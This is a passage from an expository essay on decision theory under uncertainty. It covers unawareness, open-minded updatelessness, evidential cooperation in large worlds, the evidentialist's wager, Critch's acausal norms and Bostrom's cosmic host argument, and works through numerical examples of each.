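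You could also force yourself to pick a best guess. This always produces an answer, but as the table shows, the answer may depend on how you choose a middle value. Using indifference to set a prior had the same problem. A defender of best guesses can say that you have to choose, and that your choice will reveal roughly what odds you accept. But paying once shows only that you paid, not that you had a reason to think *q* was above 0.2.

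Opposing counterparts strengthen the case for keeping under most of these rules. Suppose you know only that the difference between the probabilities of the two judges of character is somewhere from −0.3 to 0.3. Paying requires a difference above 0.1. Maximality still permits both acts, but the midpoint is zero, so a best guess favours keeping. Keeping also risks less, since it could leave you at most 2 units worse off than paying, while paying could leave you 4 units worse off than keeping. Not knowing which judge is likelier is different from knowing that they are equally likely, but only maximality treats the two situations differently here.

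Gathering evidence can narrow a range or move it far enough to settle your choice. Suppose your only doubt is whether anyone is there, and you hear a hum that is four times as likely if someone is. Updating every number in a range of 0.01 to 0.6 gives a range of roughly 0.04 to 0.86. After three independent hums, the lowest number is about 0.39, and paying is the better choice at every number in the range.

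But if you begin with every number between 0 and 1, the range never narrows. However many hums you hear, some prior was low enough that its posterior is still below 0.2. *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, published by the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, calls this inertia. People who want to allow for every possible opinion about unseen counterparts may therefore be unable to learn anything about them. In practice, you seldom get evidence like the hum, so you will probably keep the range you started with.

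### Possibilities you have not thought of

Before anyone had described No-mega, a person calculating the value of paying Omega would have left No-mega out, without assigning it even a low probability. Philosophers call this unawareness. It differs from ordinary uncertainty because you can't list the possibilities you are unaware of, so you can't assign them probabilities.

*Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) argues that this undermines attempts to do the most good for everyone, everywhere. So much of what matters on that scale is beyond our imagination that we can't trust our sense of how the unimagined consequences add up. DiGiovanni proposes an expected value that accounts for unawareness, and holds that it is too imprecise to rank any strategy above another. If so, the impartial good gives us no reason to choose one strategy over another,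 and we should suspend judgment about which is better.

Someone might agree that we have no precise expected values and still insist on saying which of two acts seems better overall. *Cluelessness*, a summary of the argument, treats this appeal to best guesses as a separate issue. It argues that we should not always force such a comparison, because our grasp of the possible consequences is too coarse to support it.

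One reply is that people often act well without being aware of every relevant possibility. A chess beginner who takes free pieces will usually do better than one who moves at random, even though beginners overlook most of what a stronger player would see and a move that wins a pawn is sometimes a blunder. Chess programs can't examine every line of play either, but they can estimate when further search is unlikely to change their choice.

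The comparison with chess is encouraging for decisions that resemble earlier ones. Chess games end, so players and programs can find out which habits work. But nobody has found out how a bargain with an unseen counterpart turned out, so we have no record to check whether our guesses about them are better than chance.

If a self-interested person in the two rooms ignores the unknown possibilities and saves the one unit that is certain, they are in effect assuming that everything they haven't thought of adds up to less than a unit. If DiGiovanni is right, they can't defend that estimate any better than the others. His argument is about impartial altruists, though, and it is less worrying for someone whose concerns are narrow enough that most unimagined events wouldn't affect them.

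### Should an updateless agent revise its prior?

Suppose you committed to paying Omega and only later learned of No-mega. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, consider what a follower of UDT should do after such a discovery. They worry that early AI systems, seeking an advantage over rivals, might rush into commitments before thinking of everything that matters.

Their example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. Alice's opponent moves first but can predict how she will respond. If both dare, they crash and Alice gets −10. If she swerves after the opponent dares, she gets −1, and if she dares and the opponent swerves, she gets 0. A normal opponent swerves if it predicts that she would dare in response. Alice therefore commits to daring whatever happens, and expects 0.

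Then the opponent dares. Alice now realizes that some opponents might be crazy and dare regardless. A closed-minded agent ignores the new idea and dares as planned. An open-minded agent asks what probability it should have given to crazy opponents at the start, had it thought of them. If that probability is *p*, a policy of daring is worth −10*p*, and one of swerving when the opponent dares is worth −1, so Alice should swerve if *p* is above 1/10. If she decides that *p* should have been one half, swerving improves the value of her policy from −5 to −1.

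Revising a prior in this way differs from updating on the evidence. Suppose Alice decides that *p* should have been 0.05. A normal opponent would have foreseen her policy and swerved, so an opponent who dares is almost certainly crazy. She should still dare, because the policy of daring was worth −0.5 from the start and swerving was worth −1. Like the person who pays Omega after tails, she accepts a loss in the actual case because her policy looked better beforehand.

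Open-mindedness has a drawback too, because opponents can exploit it. If a normal opponent foresees that daring will make Alice think of crazy opponents and swerve, it will dare. She then gets −1 against an opponent that would have swerved if she had been closed-minded. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both follow the best policy by its revised prior and avoid such exploitation. They think following the best policy matters more. An agent that prioritizes avoiding exploitation will sometimes have to follow a policy it no longer thinks is best, and may crash into an opponent that really is crazy.

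The same reasoning applies to a person who discovers No-mega. An open-minded follower of UDT stops paying if the prior they should have had gives No-mega more than about a third of the combined probability of No-mega and Omega. Anyone who stood to gain from the refusal would then have a reason to mention No-mega to them.

It is still unclear how to decide what the earlier prior should have been. A popular proposal, reverse Bayesianism, is that learning of a new possibility shouldn't change the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones. After hearing about No-mega, you would still think Omega's coin was as likely to land heads as tails. But the proposal doesn't determine how much probability to give No-mega, which is what the decision depends on. Some philosophers also reject it as a general rule, because discovering a possibility can be evidence about how the old ones compare.

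abramdemski would allow for more than newly discovered possibilities. Suppose Omega comes back every week, asks for another $100, and explains that it is still using the result of the first toss. Had the coin landed heads, it would have brought you $10,000 every week instead. Under UDT, if it was right to pay once, it is right to pay every week forever. abramdemski expects many people to feel foolish by the hundredth week, and considers a rule on which an agent eventually updates on each fact it learns. It would pay for a while and then stop. The rule would also eventually free the agent from Lizard World. A commenter replies that you can't have the benefits of updating and of not updating in the same decision, so an agent can only choose which of them to give up in each case.

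A later proposal, abramdemski's *Geometric UDT* (2025), replaces the fixed prior with a bargain among the hypotheses in it. If they reach no deal, the agent does what an updating agent would do. Otherwise, it follows the policy that maximises the product of their gains, as in the Nash bargaining solution.

The motivating example is an AI that must serve human values but starts out unsure whether humans value puppies or rainbows. Making rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and making puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Suppose that humans, whichever they value, also care equally about what the AI would have made in the other case. Always making rainbows has an expected utility of 100, while making what humans actually value has an expected utility of 95. An agent following UDT would therefore make rainbows even after learning that humans value puppies. Under the bargain,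 the agent can't completely ignore either hypothesis.

Opposing counterparts are a serious problem for this method. Suppose one hypothesis is that Omega exists and the other is that No-mega does. An updating agent refuses to pay Omega, so without a deal it already gets the full $10,000 under the No-mega hypothesis, and any willingness to pay would reduce that amount. The negotiation therefore ends in refusal, even if No-mega has a probability of one in a billion. abramdemski acknowledges that one pair of hypotheses with exactly opposite utilities is enough to block the method, and that a very broad prior may contain an opposite for every hypothesis. The suggested remedy is to look for a policy that benefits a large enough coalition of hypotheses instead of all of them, but someone would then have to decide which hypotheses to leave out.

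## Does a very large universe make cooperation with unseen agents rational?

A universe much larger than the part we can see almost certainly contains other agents to cooperate with. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, argues that you have a reason to help them, because taking their values into account is evidence that distant agents who reason like you are taking yours into account. He called the idea multiverse-wide superrationality, but most writers now call it evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

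### The premises

Oesterheld starts from a variant of Hofstadter's game. Twenty people receive the same letter. Anyone who cooperates adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other nineteen, and anyone who defects adds $5 to their own. They get $38 each if all cooperate and $5 each if all defect. Whatever the others do, you are $5 richer if you defect, so CDT recommends defecting. But suppose the probability that each of the others cooperates is higher by *d* if you cooperate. Under EDT, cooperating is then worth 38*d* dollars to you, so you should cooperate when *d* is above 5/38, or about 0.13. With only one other player, cooperating would be worth at most $2, so you should defect even against an exact copy.

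Distant agents resemble these players only if there are many of them, which a very large universe makes likely, and if some of them think about such decisions much as you do but want different things. If they all shared your values, you would already serve their wishes by serving your own, and you would have nothing to exchange. Oesterheld thinks that agents who reason like you but have different values exist, because an agent's skill at choosing how to reach its goals does not determine what those goals are.

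Both you and they must also care about what happens far away. The occupant of the second room could send money to your account, but an agent beyond the horizon can only change its own surroundings. You gain from that only if you care what those surroundings are like, perhaps because you want less suffering everywhere. Likewise, you can do nothing for an agent that doesn't care about your part of the universe. The person in the two rooms who cares only about her own total therefore gains nothing from ECL.

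Finally, the right decision theory must count dependence that does not come from causation, as EDT does and FDT sometimes does.

Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering, in a world where little suffering is left. She can keep reducing it, which gains 1 unit by her own standards, or she can create a happy society that makes art and does science, which is worth 100 units to distant agents who value such things. Elsewhere, an agent who loves art has almost run out of interesting things to make, but her world is full of suffering that she could easily relieve. Both do much better if each serves the other's values.

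Suppose you are the one who wants to reduce suffering. A million distant agents share your aim, and a million art lovers face the same choice with the aims reversed. If you help, the chance that each of these agents helps rises by 0.001. You give up 1 unit, and you should expect about a thousand more of the agents who share your aim to do the same, which loses another 1,000 units. You should also expect about a thousand more art lovers to help you, which gains 100,000 units.

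With this many agents, a weaker link to everyone would shrink the gains and losses together, as in Treutlein's model, and you should still help. But if *d* were a hundred times smaller for the art lovers alone, you would lose 1,001 and gain 1,000. Whether you should help depends on how strong your link to agents with other values is relative to your link to agents who share yours, and a larger universe does not improve that ratio.

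### Helping someone who cannot help you

Ordinary cooperation usually requires that the person you help can help you in return, but ECL does not. Imagine three rooms, where payments go from room 1 to room 2, from room 2 to room 3, and from room 3 to room 1. Each unit paid still becomes ten. In room 1, you can help only the person in room 2, who can do nothing for you. But if all three of you reason alike, your paying is evidence that the person in room 3 is paying you. You should pay when 10*d* is above 1, just as with two rooms.

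ECL also differs from the usual picture of acausal trade. Nobody in the circle has to predict you in particular or reward you for anything, and the person in room 3 pays for the same reason you do.

If the rooms are in a line, the person in room 1 can give but nobody can give to them. If you know you are in room 1, EDT recommends keeping your unit. The person in room 2 can work this out, so they expect nothing and keep theirs. Suppose instead that you have an offer but don't know whether you are in room 1 or room 2. There is an even chance that someone can give to you, so giving is worth 5*d* − 1 more than keeping, and you should give if *d* is above 0.2. Differences in power between civilisations could produce such lines, since an old civilisation may be able to do a great deal for a young one that can do almost nothing in return.

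However, Oesterheld argues that you gain only by helping agents who themselves cooperate for this sort of reason. If you help agents who would never cooperate, you can expect agents like you to do the same, but you are not one of the agents they would be helping.

### What it recommends

Oesterheld argues that, to get the most from cooperation, all participants should maximize the same weighted sum of their utilities, with weights that give each of them the same gain from the compromise. Treutlein's later work on bargaining, discussed above, gives reasons to divide the gains differently. Either way, you act on a set of values that includes those of distant agents, instead of asking what each of them would do for you.

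Few people can build a society for distant art lovers, so Oesterheld recommends more modest steps: promoting ordinary cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection. He thinks the most important step may be to ensure that future superintelligent AI systems reason correctly about decision theory, because our successors will be better than we are at finding out how to benefit distant agents.

Many people would favour pluralism and reflection even without ECL, so for them ECL changes only how much weight these aims deserve. Oesterheld also thinks ECL has few implications for how people on Earth should treat one another. You usually know so much about the people you deal with that your own choice adds little evidence about theirs.

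### The evidentialist's wager

*The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) argues that an altruist who accepts CDT, but is not completely certain of it, may have a reason to take part even though CDT itself seems to give her none.

In a medical version of Newcomb's problem, box A holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B holds ten doses if a predictor expected you to take only box B, and is otherwise empty. The predictor is right 99% of the time. Under causal decision theory (CDT), you should take both boxes, because that saves one more life whatever is in box B. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), taking only box B saves an expected 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives, while taking both saves an expected 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11 = 1.1 lives. So 8.8 lives are at stake if EDT is right, and one if CDT is right.

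Suppose you are 99% confident in CDT and 1% confident in EDT, and you weight the stakes under each theory by your confidence in it. That gives 0.99 lives for taking both boxes and 0.088 for taking one, so you take both. For the two to be equal, the stakes under EDT would have to be 99 lives, which is 11.25 times as high.

Other people can make up the difference, because some who live elsewhere or in the future will face similar choices and approach them as you do. If your taking one box is evidence that each of them is one percentage point likelier to do the same, each adds 0.01 × 8.8, or 0.088 lives, to the stakes under EDT. With 1,025 such people the stakes reach 99 lives, and with any more you should take one box. The stakes under CDT stay at one life, because your choice has no causal effect on theirs.

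That number is small compared with the 10<sup>16</sup> future lives that Earth alone could sustain, according to an estimate by Bostrom that MacAskill and colleagues quote. The wager may therefore need only a long future, not a vast universe. Few of those people will ever face Newcomb's problem, but the argument is meant to cover any choice on which EDT and CDT disagree. It also works for someone who is unsure between CDT and FDT. It does require altruism, because someone who wanted the money in the boxes only for themselves wouldn't care how much strangers found in theirs.

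CDT and EDT disagree about ECL. In the example of suffering and art, helping loses 1 unit under CDT and gains about 99,000 under EDT. If you weight these stakes by your confidence in each theory, helping is the better choice as long as your confidence in EDT is above about one in 99,000.

### Should you hedge between decision theories?

MacAskill and colleagues argue that you should take your uncertainty about decision theories into account, rather than simply follow whichever theory is correct. In their example, box A is known to be empty, and box B holds $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box. Also taking box A makes no difference under CDT, but under EDT it makes you $980,000 worse off on average. Taking it therefore seems foolish even if you are 90% sure that CDT is correct.

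They also imagine that a time machine has delivered a $5 book from the year 10,000 that proves which decision theory is correct. Under either theory, buying the book and then acting correctly is slightly worse than acting correctly without it, so if people should simply follow the correct theory, they should never buy the book. But refusing to spend $5 looks reckless when ten lives may be at stake.

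These examples make hedging attractive, but a rule for weighing decision theories against each other is itself a kind of decision theory, and you can be unsure about it too. Under a rival rule, you act on whichever theory you find most probable. If you want to weigh the two rules, you need a third, and there is no obvious place to stop. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that they have no solution to this regress, and argue only that if you ought to hedge, you should generally do what EDT recommends.

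Hedging also requires a common scale, on which a life at stake under EDT counts for as much as a life at stake under CDT. MacAskill and colleagues think this scale is easy to justify, because EDT and CDT use different probabilities but assign the same value to each outcome. A causal theorist would be glad if distant strangers received the cure, but she denies that your taking one box would cause them to receive it.

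A critic may suspect that such a scale guarantees that EDT wins. A similar worry arises in comparing total and average utilitarianism. If we assume that both views assign the same stakes in a world with one person, then giving everyone in a world of a billion people one extra unit of welfare matters a billion times more on the total view than on the average view. The total view then prevails in almost every disagreement, and some philosophers reject the scale for that reason.

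MacAskill and colleagues answer that their own scale sometimes favours CDT. Suppose the boxes hold money for a good charity, with $10,000 in box A and possibly $20,000 in box B. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the stakes are $10,000 under CDT and $9,600 under EDT. Then suppose you have an evil twin who always chooses as you do. His boxes hold half as much money as yours, and he gives it to an organisation that undoes the charity's work dollar for dollar. The stakes fall to $4,800 under EDT but stay at $10,000 under CDT.

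The reply shows that a very large universe doesn't always favor EDT. This does little to help the causal theorist's case, since MacAskill and colleagues think that such exceptions are very rare and that in nearly all other cases the number of correlated agents is enough to favor EDT.

### Agents who do the opposite

Some distant agents might tend to take both boxes when you take one. If there were as many of these anti-correlated agents as correlated ones, the effects of the two groups would cancel out. If there were many more anti-correlated agents, EDT would recommend taking both boxes.

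MacAskill and colleagues think, by induction, that correlated agents are more common than anti-correlated ones, since you should expect others to resemble you unless you have a reason to think you are special. They add that an exact balance would be a striking coincidence, so if you doubt that correlated agents are the majority, you should think that anti-correlated agents are. The stakes under EDT would then still be enormous.

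That second point is weaker than it looks. Suppose you are sure that one group outnumbers the other by a million, but you think each is equally likely to be the larger. Your taking one box is then as likely to be bad news about the distant agents as good news, so it doesn't change how many lives you expect them to save, and the stakes under EDT go back to 8.8 lives. An imbalance matters to your choice only if you have some idea which group is larger. The same problem came up with Omega and No-mega.

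Here, though, it is enough to think correlated agents slightly more likely than not to be in the majority. If you put the chance at 50.1%, the expected surplus is 0.002 × 1,000,000, or 2,000 agents, which is more than the 1,025 required. You have some reason to think the chance is above 50%. You know of one agent who reasons as you do, which is yourself. Habits of reasoning that serve agents well are also likely to spread, and it is hard to see what would produce a large population that reliably does the opposite of what you do.

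These grounds don't address evil twins, agents who reason as you do but want the opposite. Good reasoning can serve almost any goal, so even if it is widespread, that doesn't make agents who share your goals more common than agents who oppose them. You might still expect fewer opponents than allies, because only a few of the many ways to want something different from you are exact opposites.

### If the universe is infinite

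An infinite universe contains infinitely many copies of you, which creates a new difficulty for the wager's case for EDT. Your copies save infinitely many lives in total whether they all take one box and save ten each, or all take both and save one each. By the standard arithmetic of infinite numbers, these totals are equal, so neither choice is better.

One way to rank the choices is to compare their expected values inside larger and larger spheres centered on you. This rule counts taking one box as better if it has the higher expected value inside every sphere beyond a certain size. As the sphere grows to include more correlated agents, the stakes under EDT increase without limit, while those under CDT stay the same. So if you have any nonzero confidence in EDT, however small, taking one box has the higher expected value in every large enough sphere.

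The trouble is that the ranking depends on where people are. If the people saved by anti-correlated agents were moved closer to you, with nothing else changed, the rule could favour taking both boxes. Yet it seems that moving people shouldn't matter if each of them is just as well off as before. MacAskill and colleagues concede that every known view of infinite value has serious problems, so for this case they conclude only that a view which avoids making most infinite worlds incomparable will probably support the wager.

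Infinity is a problem for causal decision theory as well as for ECL. Saving one life in an infinite universe doesn't change the total value, so a causal decision theorist also needs some rule to explain why the act was worthwhile.

### Is it a long shot?

Defenders of ECL argue that relying on slight links to vast numbers of strangers differs from Pascal's mugging, a gamble on a remote possibility, because a large effect is likely if the premises hold. Suppose each of a million distant agents has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of matching your choice, and those who don't match are unaffected by anything you have in common. You can be almost certain that between 900 and 1,100 agents will match you, even though your link to any one of them is slight.

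It would be different if there were one chance in a thousand that all million agents would match you and otherwise none would. The average number of matches is again a thousand, but your choice would almost certainly give you no evidence about what any of them do. The second case is a long shot because a single uncertainty applies to all the agents at once.

Some doubts about ECL apply to all distant agents at once. If CDT is correct, your links to these agents give you no reason to help any of them, however many there are. Someone who is 30% confident in EDT can accept ECL without relying on a tiny probability. But someone who gives EDT one chance in 50,000, and helps only because the wager recommends it, is in much the same position as the victim in Pascal's mugging. Another such doubt is whether agents with different values are linked at all. This doubt makes ECL depend on a tiny probability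 only if you think such links are very unlikely, and few people would claim to know that they are.

### Influence you cannot use

People who give to charity out of kindness probably resemble many other kind people, so their giving is evidence that others give too. But they can't exploit this link because, as noted earlier, a choice made for the sake of such evidence is mainly evidence about others who have also thought about it. The total influence people have through such evidence is therefore larger than the part they can use.

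The distinction makes ECL less important but doesn't by itself change what you should do. Suppose only one agent in ten has ever considered such links, and your *d* with all the others is zero. Then the gains and losses both shrink to about a tenth, unless the agents who have considered such links mostly share your values.

An agent's knowledge can also remove the evidential link between its choice and ours. An advanced civilisation might have studied enough planets like ours to know whether we will cooperate. Its own choice would then give it no evidence about ours, so under EDT it would have nothing to gain by helping us. If we could foresee this, we would have no reason to help it either. An updateless agent could cooperate anyway, and Oesterheld argues for making one's decision procedure updateless.

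### Do agents who reason alike also want the same things?

The most serious objection concerns the ratio that the example of suffering and art depended on. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) doubts that ECL can guide the choices of humans or early AI systems, and thinks it probably can't guide those of advanced superintelligences either. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't.

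How damaging this is depends on the gains from cooperation. Suppose as many agents share your values as hold other values. If each unit given up produces 100 units for the recipient, your link to agents with other values needs to be just over a hundredth as strong as your link to agents who share yours for cooperation to be worthwhile. If each unit produces only three, it needs to be over a third as strong. Adding more agents with other values may not help. If they hold 99 different sets of values, and each agent can help only one set besides its own, only about one in 99 of them will help yours.

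Agents whose choices are linked plausibly tend to have similar values too. When two agents reason alike, it is usually because they share an origin, such as similar genes or a similar upbringing, and a shared origin tends to produce similar values. Animals that look and behave the same are normally related. Unrelated species do sometimes evolve the same form, but two minds may have to match in more respects than two bodies. Besides both accepting EDT, they must weigh evidence in similar ways and have seen similar evidence. Even one person may reach different conclusions on different days, depending on her mood and on who presents the argument. Still, you at another time would surely be more likely to match your choice than an alien who has studied decision theory.

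Some critics accept ECL in theory but deny that it should change anyone's priorities in practice. Even if agents with other values are linked to you, you would still need to know what those agents want and how common each set of values is among them. A general survey of what aliens are likely to value might not help, because the few who reason enough like you could be an unrepresentative sample. If you guess badly, you give up something you care about for agents who give you nothing back. On this view, you should keep pursuing your own values until there is better evidence, and you shouldn't expect to get it.

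Defenders reply that this decision is more abstract than most. Civilisations with different resources and opportunities can each ask whether to adopt a policy of serving the values of others who reason this way. Mood and wording may affect that choice less than they affect everyday ones. Defenders also point out that people who agree about decision theory often disagree about what is valuable. Someone who doesn't know exactly what distant agents want can still favour actions that most of them would probably welcome, such as making future AI systems more cooperative.

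The point about people is good evidence that agents can reason alike without sharing values. It is weaker evidence about aliens, because those people all belong to one species and have read many of the same books. The appeal to an abstract policy is more promising, but it assumes that distant agents divide up their options in the same way. One agent may think it is deciding whether to cooperate, while another thinks it is deciding how far to trust an odd philosophical argument.

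Nobody knows how to measure these links. As the case of Alice and Bob showed, two agents might disagree about whether they are linked without either having made a mistake. Someone should give ECL some weight if they think that the gains are large and that good reasoners converge, but not if they think that similar reasoning nearly always comes with similar values. The size of the universe is not a reason to change either view.

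### Where the debate stands

A small group of people has done the research on ECL. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) and its predecessor, the Foundational Research Institute, hosted some of it. According to CLR's *Overview*, ECL is not currently one of its research priorities.

Related work has turned to how AI systems reason. Nguyen, who has led a project on acausal research with Oesterheld and another colleague, describes a dataset that tests language models on conceptual questions, like those in philosophy that have no answer key. The team hopes AI assistants that reason well about such questions can help with the research itself. The team filed its final report in 2026. DiGiovanni's challenge is less than a year old, and researchers still disagree about how strongly agents with different values are linked.

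## How can one cooperate with agents whose wishes one does not know?

In the two rooms, everyone wants money, so you know what the other person wants. But you could be sure that distant agents exist and that their choices are linked to yours without having any idea what would help them.

Suppose you control an uninhabited planet, and each distant agent who reasons as you do holds one of two values. Settlers want planets inhabited, and conservationists want them left wild. By giving up one unit of value to yourself, you could settle the planet, which would be worth 10 units to each settler and −10 to each conservationist. If a share *s* of these agents are settlers, settling is worth 20*s* − 10 to the average agent. You estimate that *s* is 0.7, so you expect it to be worth 4. If *s* is really 0.3, you will have given up a unit and made the average agent 4 units worse off.

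Even under uncertainty, settling is still a good bet if 0.7 is a fair average of all the shares you consider possible. The danger is a systematic error, such as assuming that your own species is typical. Agents who reason as you do may well make the same kind of error about what you want, and then everyone gives something up and is worse off.

### Estimating what they value

The most direct approach is to estimate how common each value is and act on the weighted compromise that Oesterheld recommends. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* treats this as the ideal but turns to rules of thumb in practice. Under this ideal, your own values count mainly as one sample of what agents want.

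Oesterheld thinks we can make educated guesses about the rest. If most civilisations evolved, or were built by others that did, then the evolutionary psychology of morality and the study of how cultures change may tell us something about them. He adds that the guesses needn't be perfect, since most people help one another without being able to describe their own values in detail.

A harder problem is that a nearly correct description of someone's values may be useless. Yudkowsky gives the example of a mind that has every human value except a dislike of boredom, and so replays one ideal experience forever. Oesterheld accepts that human values are fragile in this way, but thinks Yudkowsky overstates the point, since a repetitive happy world is still much better than one full of suffering. He also points out that someone cooperating with distant agents doesn't have to match one particular set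 of values. A slightly wrong guess still benefits agents similar to the intended ones if the values that agents actually hold fill a continuous region, but it benefits nobody if those values form small, isolated clusters. Human religions and political camps look like clusters, but Oesterheld suspects that history grouped their ideas together partly by accident, and that in a large enough universe other civilisations hold the values in between.

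We can't help some agents even if we know exactly what they want. Oesterheld imagines the Namuhs, who understand this kind of cooperation better than we do but care only about other Namuhs, whose bodies couldn't exist under our laws of physics. He also imagines brilliant mathematicians who want only new and interesting theorems, but they have probably already proved any theorem we could prove for them. An agent whose morality consists only of rules for its own conduct is equally hard to help. For example, nothing we do matters to an agent that wants only to avoid lying itself, though our honesty would help one that wants less lying everywhere.

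### Following norms that anyone could work out

Suppose you could instead spend your unit on preserving a record of everything that lives on the planet, and that settlers and conservationists would each value this at 3. The record does less good than settling if your estimate of 0.7 is right, but it still does 3 units of good if the estimate is wrong. Settling is better only when *s* is above 0.65.

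The AI researcher Andrew Critch takes this further in the forum post *Acausal normalcy*. He starts from the usual story of acausal trade, in which two civilisations simulate each other until they settle on a deal. One might make some beautiful paperclips, for example, and the other might give some animals happy lives in return. Critch thinks this is an inefficient way to cooperate, because a civilisation that produces something many others value can be rewarded by many of them at once. A gift worth 100 to one type of agent in a hundred, and nothing to the rest, is worth 1 on average, while a gift worth 2 to everyone is worth 2 on average. Civilisations can also help decide what all of them should tolerate, for instance by refusing certain kinds of trade. He therefore thinks agreement about norms matters more than any individual bargain.

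Critch also argues that civilisations can reach such agreement without simulating each other, by writing out arguments about each other instead. He cites a result in logic called Payor's lemma. Let *x* be the statement that everyone follows a certain norm, and write □*x* for "*x* is provable". Suppose the agents all follow the norm if they can prove that □*x* implies *x*, meaning that if their compliance is provable, they do comply. It follows that they comply:

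1. If *x* is true, then "□*x* implies *x*" is true as well.
2. Step 1 is provable, so if *x* is provable, "□*x* implies *x*" is provable too.
3. By the agents' rule, *x* is then true. So □*x* implies *x*.
4. Steps 1 to 3 are a proof that □*x* implies *x*, which is all the agents' rule requires. So *x* is true.

The argument is short and doesn't involve an endless chain of agents modelling agents. Critch thinks people have long done something roughly similar in moral philosophy when they ask whether a norm would still deserve support if everyone reflected on whether to support it.

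The comparison is loose, though, because steps 3 and 4 work only if the agents can prove that they all follow the rule. Two programs that have read each other's code might be able to prove this, but you have no such proof about an agent you have never observed. At best you can argue that many reflective agents would probably support the norm, which again raises the question of how closely your reasoning is linked to theirs.

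Critch's main candidates for widely shared norms concern boundaries, such as a person's skin, the fence around a garden, a firewall or a national border. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. On the largest scale, this means aliens should get our consent before visiting Earth, and distant civilisations should get it before filling our surroundings with copies of themselves. These norms require much less knowledge than a compromise between values, because you can leave someone's home alone without knowing what they keep in it.

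A comment on Critch's post argues that boundaries come before any shared utility function, because even if a very simple function could represent everyone's interests, you would have to check that no group of civilisations would unite to overthrow it. The commenter sees that as a question about boundaries. Another commenter wonders whether merging utility functions would differ from free trade between their owners.

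Norms about boundaries are more useful for ruling out actions than for deciding what to give. You can't invade a civilisation beyond the horizon, so you comply with the norm against invasion whatever you do, and nobody there gains from your compliance. You also can't ask for its consent. Critch notes that people often treat each other badly despite these norms, and he doubts that AI systems would discover and obey them automatically. He thinks reflecting on them gives people some extra reason to be honest, kind and cooperative, which most people already favour on other grounds.

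### Deferring to a cosmic host

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, a draft in outline form, Bostrom (2024) offers another way to decide what cooperation requires. His argument is roughly as follows.

1. There is probably a cosmic host, meaning one or more entities whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. It might consist of advanced civilisations in a very large universe, the makers of a simulation we live in, superintelligent machines or a god.
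2. The host may care what happens in places it does not control.
3. It can influence those places indirectly. It can act on things their inhabitants care about elsewhere, depending on how it expects them to behave, and they can take this into account.
4. Its members may have norms, either because they developed similar preferences or because each adjusts its conduct to what it expects of the others.
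5. If so, we have reasons to respect those norms.

Some of these reasons are prudential, since the host's conduct may affect things we care about, and others are moral. Bostrom compares us to a traveller sharing a sleeping compartment with people who have all asked to keep the window open, and to a guest who follows house rules even when they seem odd. On some views, the host's norms might be part of morality. On others, moral truth doesn't depend on anyone's agreement, but beings who know far more than we do about everything else are probably better judges of it too.

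Bostrom concludes from this that if we build a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, we should make it a good cosmic citizen that is modest, cooperative and respectful of the host's norms. The host might want us to build one, because a superintelligence would be better than we are at working out those norms and acting on them. The host might therefore dislike delays that make it much more likely that we never build one. By that reasoning, a six-month pause by a leading developer to check its safety measures is less of a concern than a worldwide moratorium, which might become permanent.

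He allows that the members of the host might be in conflict, in which case there may be no common norms to respect. He says we know little about what any norms would require, and he finds it very unclear whether building superintelligence sooner would make its character more or less acceptable to the host. He also says he has not tried to cover everything that should affect the decision. He even remarks that "game theory may be morally suspect," suggesting that a calculating approach might violate the norms.

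*God the Cosmic Host and AI Creation* (2024) is a favorable religious response to the argument. It claims that people who trust in a superhuman future for humanity can't coherently doubt that superhuman intelligence already exists. Even if that is right, it doesn't help us work out what such an intelligence wants.

The forum post *What can we say about the cosmic host* is more sceptical. It describes Bostrom's case as a series of assumptions, each of which depends on the earlier ones. Advanced civilisations must be rational in some recognisable sense, at least some of them must coordinate on a vast scale, and they must have stable preferences about the universe as a whole. Some of those preferences must give us reasons to act, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them.

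Each assumption could fail. Some civilisations might stay at home, hide from possible enemies or shut down for billions of years until the universe is cold enough for them to compute more efficiently. Others might avoid influencing anyone because they value diversity among civilisations. If most advanced civilisations are like this, the few that want to set rules for everyone have a weaker claim to speak for the rest. Radically different civilisations may also reason too differently for their choices to be linked.

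The post's most practical objection is that humility does little good if you don't know the norms. Bostrom's everyday examples are persuasive partly because the other passengers have asked for the window to stay open, and a guest can find out the house rules. For cases where nobody has told you the norms, he suggests asking how a dispute would look to a disinterested observer or to someone with a different evolutionary history, and keeping resources in reserve until you know more. To do the first, you again have to estimate values or look for general norms. The second is sensible if your successors will want to follow the host's norms, but Bostrom admits that they may not.

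### When wishes conflict

Armstrong describes several barriers to acausal trade, and the first is that agents may want incompatible things. Trade is easiest when each agent can serve the other's goal with almost no sacrifice of its own. For example, an agent that likes staples and one that likes green objects can both make green staples. An agent that likes green objects and one that likes blue objects have to compete for the same materials. An agent that wants more green is directly opposed to one that wants less, and each would rather the other did nothing than worked for a mixture of their goals.

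Even without direct opposition, a compromise can leave both sides worse off. Oesterheld imagines a queen who wants only paperclips and a king who wants only staples, each with a hundred tons of steel in a separate universe. If a ton always makes the same number of either, a monarch who makes some of the other's product loses an equal amount of their own, so they have nothing to gain from cooperating. If production instead becomes more efficient with scale, so that *t* tons make *t*²/100 crates, there are 100 crates of each product when each monarch makes only what they want, but only 50 of each when both divide their steel equally.

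How easily one can help an agent also depends on the form of its values. An agent that wants the largest possible total of something is easy to help, because you can make more of it, but one that cares about the average is much harder to help, because adding more may lower it. Armstrong gives the example of an agent that wants a network in which every node knows the name of every other. Visitors could extend its network, but a separate network built far away would be no use to it, because the nodes in one would not know the names of the nodes in the other.

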